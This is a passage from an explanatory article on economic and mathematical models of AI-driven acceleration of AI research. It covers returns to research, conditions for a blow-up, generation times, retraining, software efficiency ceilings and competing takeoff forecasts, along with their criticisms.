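| Divide by the growth of research input, 0.86 | r_C = 3.45 |

A capability return of 3.45 is well above 1, while Tadepalli's efficiency return is only 1.07. But the capability estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and a median of about 2 in the simulations.

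The distribution of task lengths is one weak point. The figure of 1.31 comes from the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52, which would make the capability return about 1.4 if everything else stayed the same. None of the measured tasks took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas some research projects take months.

No one has directly estimated σ between AI research tasks, either. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of the whole economy. If σ were zero, the capability return would again be about 1.4, so the condition would still hold. If both pessimistic values were correct, the return would be about 0.5 and the condition would fail.

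Unlike much of real research, METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring. If judging which direction to pursue takes an expert only minutes but is hard for AI, a measure based on task length will overstate how much of the work AI can do.

#### How often both conditions hold

The draws in Tadepalli's simulations divide as follows:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
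| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The capability condition holds in 85 percent of draws and the efficiency condition in 56 percent, so a forecaster who checked only one would overestimate the chance of acceleration. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 percent as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

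The simulation also leaves out experiment compute. Adding it as another fixed input that labour cannot easily replace would lower the share. On the other hand, the model assumes that people always keep some tasks. If AI took over every task, only the efficiency condition would have to hold in the same equations. AI systems that chose research directions better than any person would count in the model only as more efficient at that task, which may understate their contribution.

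### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

The models of Tadepalli and of Whitfill and Wu hold the supply of chips constant. If AI also speeds up chip research, better chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors with two feedback loops. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas in each sector.

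A simplified two-sector case shows how this can happen when software alone would fall short. Suppose AI does all software research, returns are 0.8, and AI labour grows by 10 percent a year. Software can then improve by only 8 percent a year in the long run, which is too little to sustain that growth in AI labour, so progress slows.

Now suppose AI also does 5 percent of chip research, where the history of Moore's law implies returns of about 5. With a fixed human staff, the same 10 percent growth in AI labour raises effort in chip research by 0.5 percent a year, and chips improve by 2.5 percent. If better chips run proportionally more AI researchers, software and chips together support growth in AI labour of 10.5 percent, and progress accelerates. With r_S for the returns in software, r_H for those in hardware and a for the share of hardware research that AI does, the condition is:

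r_S + a r_H > 1

The total in this example is 1.05, just above the threshold, so the acceleration would be very slight. If λ is 1, each doubling of AI labour would eventually be less than 1 percent shorter than the one before. If AI did 20 percent of chip research, the total would be 1.8 and each doubling would be about 9 percent shorter. The equation does not account for factories having to make each new generation of chips before anyone could use it.

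Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result from a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, technology becomes infinite in the model within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as tasks are automated fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's capability condition. A fixed 5 percent share would not be enough if the remaining tasks became weak links.

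Jones and Tonetti also let AI improve the production of both goods and ideas, but the economy in their model accelerates far more slowly. In the March 2026 version, if automation continues at its past pace across American business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

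The simulations differ mainly in what AI can already do when they begin. Davidson and colleagues start with fully automated software research, while Jones and Tonetti start with today's economy and automate its tasks gradually, with a σ of 0.3 that makes each remaining task a severe constraint. Jones and Tonetti's slow results are therefore better evidence about the growth of the whole economy than about a laboratory where AI already does nearly all the work. In the slower of their two scenarios, income follows almost the same path over the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never automate the last 3 percent.

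## Model generations, functional form and ceilings

In several of the models above, technology becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Ord traces the blow-up to two assumptions that modellers usually make for convenience. One is that the pace of research rises as a power of the technology level. The other is that each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it.

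### The integral test

Suppose AI systems do all the research, so the pace of progress depends only on the technology level:

dA/dt = f(A)

At a pace of f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time. Adding up the time for every gain from the starting level to infinity gives:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A(0) to infinity

If this total is finite, technology becomes infinite at t*. If it is infinite, technology may grow very fast but stays finite at every date. In both cases, progress stops unless f(A) stays above zero at every level of A.

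When f(A) is a power law and λ exceeds β, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. These times have a finite sum, so under a power law any faster-than-exponential growth makes A infinite in finite time.

If f(A) is kA log A, where k is a constant, the growth rate is proportional to log A, which goes up by the same amount with every doubling of A. The doublings still get shorter, but their lengths roughly follow the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum has no limit. Technology therefore outgrows every exponential curve without ever becoming infinite.

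The table compares the logarithmic case with a power law in which λ is 1 and r is 2. The first doubling takes six months in both, and A starts at 2 in the logarithmic case.

| Doublings completed | Months, power law | Months, A log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| 40 | 20.5 | 32.1 |
| Unlimited | 20.5 | Never |

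After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the two equations differ by only a month, so noisy data on AI progress could not distinguish them. But one predicts infinite technology before the end of the second year, which the logarithmic equation never predicts. The choice matters less for large but finite gains. For example, the logarithmic equation predicts forty doublings, which make software about a trillion times as efficient, only a year later than the other equation does.

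Economists use power laws because a single exponent can describe slowing, steady or accelerating growth. But a power law can't describe growth that is faster than exponential but never blows up, so a modeller who chooses one rules out such growth before looking at any data.

In Ord's example of how A log A could arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form for the same reason, and preferred it partly because it avoids infinite knowledge. Ord thinks such cases cover a narrow range, since duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth below it. Even a slightly faster pace, proportional to A times the square of log A, would make technology infinite in finite time.

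The test depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. If a capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, a forecaster using a power law would infer a blow-up. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, the capability would be finite at every date. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore evidence of acceleration over the range the data cover, and much weaker evidence about what happens beyond it.

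### Generation time

An improved AI system can help with research only after its developer has built it. Ord finds that generation time, the time each cycle of improvement takes, matters more for a blow-up than the size of each improvement.

Two imaginary laboratories both start at level 10. One takes six months for every generation, but each new system's level is the square of its predecessor's. The other adds only 10 to the level with each generation, but its first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

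| Generations completed | Fixed time: months elapsed | Fixed time: level | Halving time: months elapsed | Halving time: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 10,000 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 | 18 | 100 million | 10.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 24 | 10^16 | 11.25 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 10^1024 | 11.99 | 110 |

The laboratory with fixed generations completes only two a year, so its level stays finite at every date, however large each finite gain is. The laboratory whose generations halve in length completes infinitely many before the end of month 12, so even equal gains of 10 take it past every finite level by then.

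Ord's general theorem is that technology blows up if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Meeting one condition easily does not make up for failing the other.

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total, and shrinking times don't guarantee that. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the nth 12/n, the first hundred take about five years and the first million about 14, and the total has no limit. The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their sum is unlimited.

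This difference can be hard to see from doubling times. In the laboratory with fixed generations, each generation contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero, but there is still no blow-up.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result by adding a delay to the idea production equation. In their model, AI labour depends on software from some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's software. They prove that any fixed delay prevents a blow-up, whatever the value of r.

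Growth in their model can still be enormous. They use the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, technology becomes infinite in less than 17 months. With a three-month delay, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so the number of doublings grows exponentially. Solving the equation step by step gives a thousandfold gain after about 33 months and another about 11 months later.

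The proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements help instantly. Better tools around an existing model help almost instantly, since a developer can use them without training a new model. Ord estimates that such changes take seconds, compared with months for better pretraining (the main training run) and decades for a new way of printing chips. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its own tools while the underlying model stayed the same would probably soon run out of useful changes.

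Ord therefore expects generation times to reach a minimum. If the halving laboratory could not shorten its generations below one day, it would then add 10 a day and reach only about 3,700 after two years, far behind the laboratory with fixed generations. If each generation instead multiplied the level by a constant factor, growth would settle into a very fast exponential. Ord finds this second outcome quite plausible. Growth would speed up while automation shortened the generation time, continue at a steady rate set by the speed of the machines, and finally level off at a ceiling.

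None of this makes the process safe or slow. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

### Retraining from scratch

The most obvious obstacle to shorter generations is that developers train each major model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a leading training run takes about three months and that major models come one to two years apart. If research sped up a hundredfold and training still took three months, training would take up almost all of each generation.

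The reply is that a developer can use better software to train a model faster instead of training a better one. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a given model, the same chips can train that model in half the time.

Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the developer must also halve the training time to double the pace, which takes a sixth doubling of software. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer but does not stop. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling of software would double the pace, retraining raises the number to two and slows acceleration by half.

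The same adjustment works with the equation above. When AI does all the research, the pace of progress doubles after 1/(λ−β) doublings of software, and retraining adds one to that number. With Chan and colleagues' values, the number of doublings rises from about 2.6 to 3.6.

A second calculation gives a longer delay. Here AI has just taken over all research, and half of the chips do research while the other half continually retrain the system. The table gives the months until software becomes infinite in the model:

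| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the time if training runs have already shortened to 30 days when AI takes over AI research, and triples it if they still take 100 days. Forethought attributes the gap between these results and the 20 percent estimate to their different starting points. The 20 percent estimate assumes developers shorten training runs gradually as research speeds up, whereas the simulation starts with long runs and very fast research. Retraining would therefore cause a greater delay if AI took over research suddenly than if it did so gradually.

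The retraining scenario also splits the chips, so research gets only half as much computing power, which by itself would roughly double the time. But the simulation leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as running the same model with less computing power, and these could make progress faster.

Forethought's reply works as long as training time can keep halving. That is a reasonable assumption for the first few halvings, which would shorten a 100-day run to less than two weeks. But halving the computation halves the time only if the remaining work can still run on many chips at once, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could otherwise slow progress much more. Once training time reaches a minimum, so does generation time, and Ord's theorem rules out a blow-up. The reply therefore supports a period of acceleration, but not the infinite endpoint of Forethought's simulation.

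### How forecasters estimate the ceiling

Software efficiency must have some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. Takeoff depends on how far that limit lies above the first fully automated AI researchers. In its study of the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion, Forethought estimates this distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and uses a middle value of 11.

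The estimate starts from the human brain, which performs very roughly 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. If the first AI system able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train and matches an expert for the same running cost, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

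Human learning is not the limit either, so Forethought lists ways to improve on it and guesses how much each might add:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
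| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then adds the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning.

The largest item in the list depends on extrapolating from language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. A brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming it handles one a second. By the standard of language models, it is far too large for the amount of data it learns from. But Forethought notes that brains may follow a different rule.

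There is little historical support for gains of this size. The largest gain in training efficiency that Forethought cites is a hundredfold over three years, for models equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Reaching even the lowest estimate of the ceiling would require a gain 10,000 times larger.

An earlier estimate by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put the room for improvement at about 13 orders of magnitude. It makes the same comparison with the brain, so it is not independent support. The paper also estimates a limit for chips, which, unlike the limit for software, can be based on a physical law. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which leaves room for chips to become about six orders of magnitude more efficient, unless engineers can build computers that avoid erasing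 bits.

Progress could also stop well below the physical limit. Ord points out that the best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible algorithm of another kind, and that the first automated researchers might not be good enough to find the alternative. Training data could also run short, especially for skills that people can't easily put into words. A separate Forethought essay examines this objection, including the worry that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked for a data shortage severe enough to stop progress from accelerating, but was sceptical that one exists.

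A narrower measure can also become infinite even if general ability has a ceiling. If a system's accuracy at one kind of task rises to 100 percent, the average time between its mistakes on that task becomes infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, which a system could achieve while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning.

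### How returns fall near the ceiling

A constant r lets software improve without limit, so a model with a ceiling needs a rule for how r falls. Forethought subtracts the same amount from r with every doubling of software, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r₀ is its starting value, X the number of doublings to the ceiling and x the number completed, then:

r = r₀(1 − x/X)

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the ceiling. With Forethought's central r₀ of 1.2, that fraction is a sixth. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends after a gain of about 70-fold, and progress slows over the remaining nine orders of magnitude. With an r₀ of 2.4, acceleration continues for more than six orders of magnitude.

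The distance to the ceiling therefore matters less than it might seem when r starts only slightly above 1. With an r₀ of 1.2, acceleration ends after a tenfold gain if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after a gain of about 460-fold if it is 16 orders of magnitude away.

These results depend on r falling in a straight line, an assumption that Forethought says could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns could worsen much earlier if large gains need huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips cannot run. Or they might not worsen until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

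Ord's example of a ceiling resembles the second case. In logistic growth, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, the growth rate is still 90 percent of its original value when technology has reached a tenth of its maximum. If r declined in the same way, progress would keep accelerating through most of the distance to the ceiling, even if r started at only 1.2.

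## From returns to a forecast of takeoff speed

An estimate of r shows whether software progress would accelerate, but not how many years of progress would happen in a single year. To forecast that, a forecaster also needs to know how fast research goes when AI first takes over, how much faster it gets with extra labour, and how much room for improvement remains. Forethought's simulation, which Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025, combines these inputs in a few lines of code.

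They assume that one developer uses AI for all of its research, that its stock of chips stops growing, and that nobody pauses to study new systems, test their safety or assess legal risks. They report results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. They assume that half of that progress came from software and half from computing power, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

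### What goes into the simulation

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million. Davidson and Houlden choose 30 AI systems per researcher, each as capable as the person it replaces and thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold.

They estimate the initial speed-up in software progress in several ways. One method uses the idea production equation with λ at 0.6 and labour as half of the research input. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having researchers who think 30 times as fast raises it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The two changes together make progress about 15 times as fast. Other methods rely on the judgement of AI researchers, or on the background research for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress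 published in 2025.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers' direct estimates | 10 |
| The same researchers' estimates, adding up separate sources | 28 |
| Researchers' estimates of how much less computing power would slow them down | 21 |
| Idea production equation | 15 |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of separate sources | 5 for a weaker system, 417 for a stronger one |

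Davidson and Houlden choose a middle value of 8, lower than all but one of these figures. They reason that earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

The simulation also uses a value for p, the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. It equals λ (0.6) times labour's share of the research input (0.5), or 0.3. The values of r come from the adjusted image-recognition estimate, and the distance to the ceiling comes from the comparison with human learning.

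| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more AI researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### One run by hand

According to Davidson and Houlden, software's value to AI research has recently doubled every three months, or four times a year. Since software accounts for half of all progress, a year of overall progress is equivalent to eight software doublings, and a ceiling 11 years of progress away is 88 doublings away.

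The simulation repeats three steps:

1. Software doubles, and the clock moves forward by the current doubling time.
2. The doubling time is multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
3. r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

With the middle values, the initial speed-up cuts the doubling time from three months to 11.4 days. For the second step, 1/r − 1 is −0.167, and multiplying by p gives −0.05. Since 2^−0.05 is 0.966, the next doubling takes 0.966 times as long, or 11.0 days. Then r falls by 1.2/88, from 1.200 to 1.186, and the calculation repeats.

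| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | r | Days for the next doubling | Software pace compared with before | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 8.0 times | 0 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9.2 | 10.0 times | 1 |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 10.7 times | 1.9 |
| 24 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 9.7 | 9.5 times | 3 |
| 32 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 13.8 | 6.6 times | 4 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 26.8 | 3.4 times | 5 |

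The developer gets about 4.4 years of progress in the first year. Most of this comes from the initial speed-up, since acceleration then raises the pace only from 8 to 10.7 times its pre-automation level. After less than five months, r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. By the ninth month, it is slower than the initial eightfold pace, though still several times as fast as before automation.

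The next table moves one input at a time to the end of its range and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Progress in the first year at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| r (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Ceiling (6 or 16 years away) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| p (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

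The initial speed-up affects progress from the first day, whereas r takes several months to make much difference. The ceiling matters most when r is high. With r at 3.6, software makes ten years of progress in about three months and then reaches the ceiling. Changing p has almost no effect here because the formula multiplies it by 1/r − 1, which is close to zero when r is close to 1. In reality a higher p would also raise the initial speed-up, but the two are separate inputs in the simulation.

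Taken literally, the 35 doublings in the first year would give the developer over 30 billion times as much research labour. Most of this increase stands for more capable systems, which the simulation converts into an equivalent number of copies, so Davidson doesn't expect that many actual copies. The simulation also assumes that each doubling of copies helps as much as the last, which would be absurd for literal copies. Davidson hopes that these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

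### The odds of a fast takeoff

To get probabilities, Davidson and Houlden draw all four inputs at random from their ranges and repeat the simulation many times.

| Progress from software alone | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between the first ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. Here, the progress would start from a system that already matches human AI researchers.

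Ten years of progress in one year is much less likely because it requires both a distant ceiling and returns that stay high for a long time. The simulation draws the ceiling uniformly from between 6 and 16 years of progress, so ten years of progress is impossible in 40 percent of the runs, whatever the other inputs. Thirty years of progress in one year is impossible in every run. Davidson and Houlden think it would take a radically new kind of AI, which their model leaves out.

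Adding the time needed to retrain each system from scratch hardly changed the probabilities. Retraining delays acceleration, but it also makes progress slow down more gradually later, because the developer can let training runs get longer again.

In another version, AI's contribution to research builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden suggest this is because the version starts earlier, when software is further from its ceiling and they assume higher returns. The main simulation leaves out any explosive progress before full automation.

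### The compute-centric model of 2023

Davidson's earlier measure of takeoff speed is the time from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. It comes from a broader model, published in 2023, in which chips keep improving and companies keep buying more of them. Like the later simulation, this model uses a semi-endogenous equation for software research, but it also covers hardware research and the gradual automation of both kinds of research.

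The model measures progress by effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It assumes that AI needs a certain amount of effective compute to do 20 percent of tasks and a larger amount to do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. The gap between the two amounts therefore has a large effect on takeoff speed.

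Davidson's median estimate for the time between them was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson also gave a 65 percent chance that software progress alone would accelerate at some point, and guessed that the acceleration would last for two or three orders of magnitude.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted full automation in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, without any change to the equations.

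### Research taste and the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, released its own model in December 2025. The model divides AI development into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, becoming what the project calls an Automated Coder. In the second, AI comes to match the best human researchers at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It is then a Superhuman AI Researcher, and people no longer add anything to AI research. The third stage ends with superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional.

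Coding helps less and less in this model, because a company can soon code more experiments than it has the computing power to run. Better research taste still helps, because the company gets more out of each experiment. The forecasters therefore ask whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. The answer depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

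With the median values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling of research speed would take about 20 percent longer than the one before. But Lifland is very uncertain about these values, and in 38 percent of the simulations successive doublings get shorter.

Takeoff can still be fast when they don't, because the company's computing power keeps growing. In Lifland's version, superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder in 26 percent of the simulations and within three years in 43 percent. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy.

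Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since revised the group's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adding the training runs that a company needs before it can use its software improvements. This made takeoff somewhat slower, whereas retraining had almost no effect on Davidson and Houlden's probabilities. To allow for delays that the model may have missed, Halstead also sets a six-month minimum for the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations.

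The same update changed how the forecasters date the start of takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast. Kokotajlo expected the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, to double every five months, and coding to be fully automated when programmers were 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The full model also lets AI speed up its own development, so the gain grows faster as full automation approaches.

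In November, after METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, the forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

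### Three centuries of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, applies the idea production equation to technology as a whole. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the returns to research are about 0.3. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, returns this low would make progress slow from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse still calculate that a decade could bring over 300 years of progress.

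The calculation starts when AI's total research effort matches that of human researchers. In its conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI research doesn't feed back into better AI. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run AI doubles. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

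At the old rate of 1.25 percent a year, technology would improve by 13 percent in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would instead improve about 50-fold, equivalent to about 300 years of progress at the old rate. Solving the equation directly with these inputs gives a smaller gain of about 33-fold, or 280 years, which is still far more than a century.

In this calculation, ideas get much harder to find, but research effort grows so quickly that progress speeds up. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that effort grows fivefold every year for a decade.

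Many fields also depend on laboratories, slow experiments and human trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow ones in medicine. Researchers with abundant AI labour could also plan each physical experiment far more carefully. The first reply works only if progress in one field can replace progress in another. If the slowest fields hold back the rest, as weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's model, a theoretical breakthrough may be of little use until someone can build and test it.

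### Why one equation gives different forecasts

| Model | What drives growth in research effort | Starting point | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Better software, better chips and more spending | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | 2.9 years until AI can do all of them |
| Forethought | Better software only | AI does all AI research, with 900 times the labour | 57% chance of 3 years of progress in one |
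| AI Futures Project, Lifland's values | Better software and more computing power | AI does all coding | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Assumed growth of fivefold a year | AI research effort matches human effort | Over 300 years of technology in a decade |

Takeoff is slower in a forecast that holds computing power fixed. A developer that tripled its stock of chips could run three times as many AI researchers and experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, research would then go 3^0.6, or about 1.9, times as fast. The developer could also train larger models, which the simulation doesn't count.

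Two forecasters can also give different numbers for the same events because they start measuring at different times. If Davidson and Houlden had required ten times as much labour for full automation, instead of 900 times, their simulation would have started earlier and more slowly. If they had required 100,000 times as much, a large part of the software intelligence explosion would have happened before the simulation began.

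The largest differences come from how r changes as software improves. In the run calculated by hand, r falls steadily from 1.2, and the first year brings 4.4 years of progress. If r stayed at 1.2 and there were no ceiling, each doubling would take 96.6 percent as long as the one before, and software would become infinite after 11 months. The two versions start from the same data, and after two months they differ by less than one doubling.

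### The case that acceleration may never come

Steve Newman, a software engineer who examined the 2023 model in detail, argues that AI could take over AI research without progress ever accelerating. He accepts that acceleration is possible but disputes the common view that it is inevitable.

Part of the argument is about the years when people and AI work together. Companies will have to keep changing how they organise projects, and will waste some of AI's potential while they do. The tasks left for people may be the hardest ones, which only senior researchers can do, so most staff whose work AI takes over could not move to them. Senior researchers might also lose touch with the details once they stop doing routine work.

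Newman also expects progress to get harder near human level. AI systems have learned mostly from data that people produced, and such data may be less useful for surpassing people. As AI becomes more powerful, security measures and coordination between companies and governments could slow development too.

A reader who worked at OpenAI disagreed about the data, arguing that AI systems at human level could produce and check work for each other to learn from, as mathematicians learn from each other's proofs. The reader also guessed that if colleagues had access to AI that matched their skills and worked 100 times as fast, their research would go about ten times as fast, even with limited computing power.

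Problems with staffing and organisation would mostly disappear once AI could do all of the research, so they are more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it. A lasting shortage of useful data would be more serious, because it would make each improvement harder to find and could keep r below 1. Davidson has since acknowledged that models of an intelligence explosion, including the 2025 simulation, don't account for data well enough.

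Newman and Davidson disagree less than it first appears. In 2023, Davidson estimated a 65 percent chance of a software acceleration, and so a 35 percent chance of none. In the 2025 simulation, r starts below 1 in about 42 percent of the runs.

### Guesses inside a model

Critics on the online forum LessWrong object to the whole method. One argued that Davidson and Houlden's 40-page paper, with its equations and random draws, looks far more rigorous than its evidence justifies. The critic asked why the paper's range for the gain from better learning algorithms, 3 to 30 times, should not extend to 300 or three million, since no known physical law rules these out. Another reader thought an openly intuitive guess would be better than a calculation when the inputs are this uncertain.

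Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is about estimating its inputs. Davidson said the calculation helped in understanding what those inputs imply and let readers put in their own. Davidson agreed that the estimate of the ceiling is especially weak and that a wider range would be reasonable. Davidson also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's claim to forecast how big the explosion would be.

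The discussion also showed how an explicit model lets people check how much a forecast depends on an assumption. A reader added up the possible gains over human learning and found that the upper end was 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 given in the paper. Davidson had capped the gains at 10 orders of magnitude, and reran the simulation with a cap of 16. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten rose from around 15 percent to about 25 percent. Someone who rejects the original cap can therefore still use the first forecast, but has much less reason to trust the second.

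That exercise can't show whether the equations themselves are wrong. The original *AI 2027* model of when AI would automate coding mistakenly left out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so AI that doubled the pace of research would have doubled it permanently. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help delayed the predicted date by about two years. All the changes together delayed it by three to five years, and AI Futures Project attributes more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence.

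The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out this sensitivity and uses a model with eight parameters instead. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged the weakness in August, and now give most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

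Such a change of data source is harder for takeoff speed, because nobody has yet observed AI doing research without humans. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures model less for takeoff than for dates, and wrote in December 2025 that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any parameter.

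## Inferring the research speed-up from observed AI progress

The forecasts above calculate a rate of progress from assumed inputs. Since late 2026, forecasters have also been able to do the reverse, because AI companies and outside evaluators have published measurements of progress from a period when AI did a growing part of the research. The equation gives the increase in research labour that could have produced that progress.

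### METR's assessment of Anthropic

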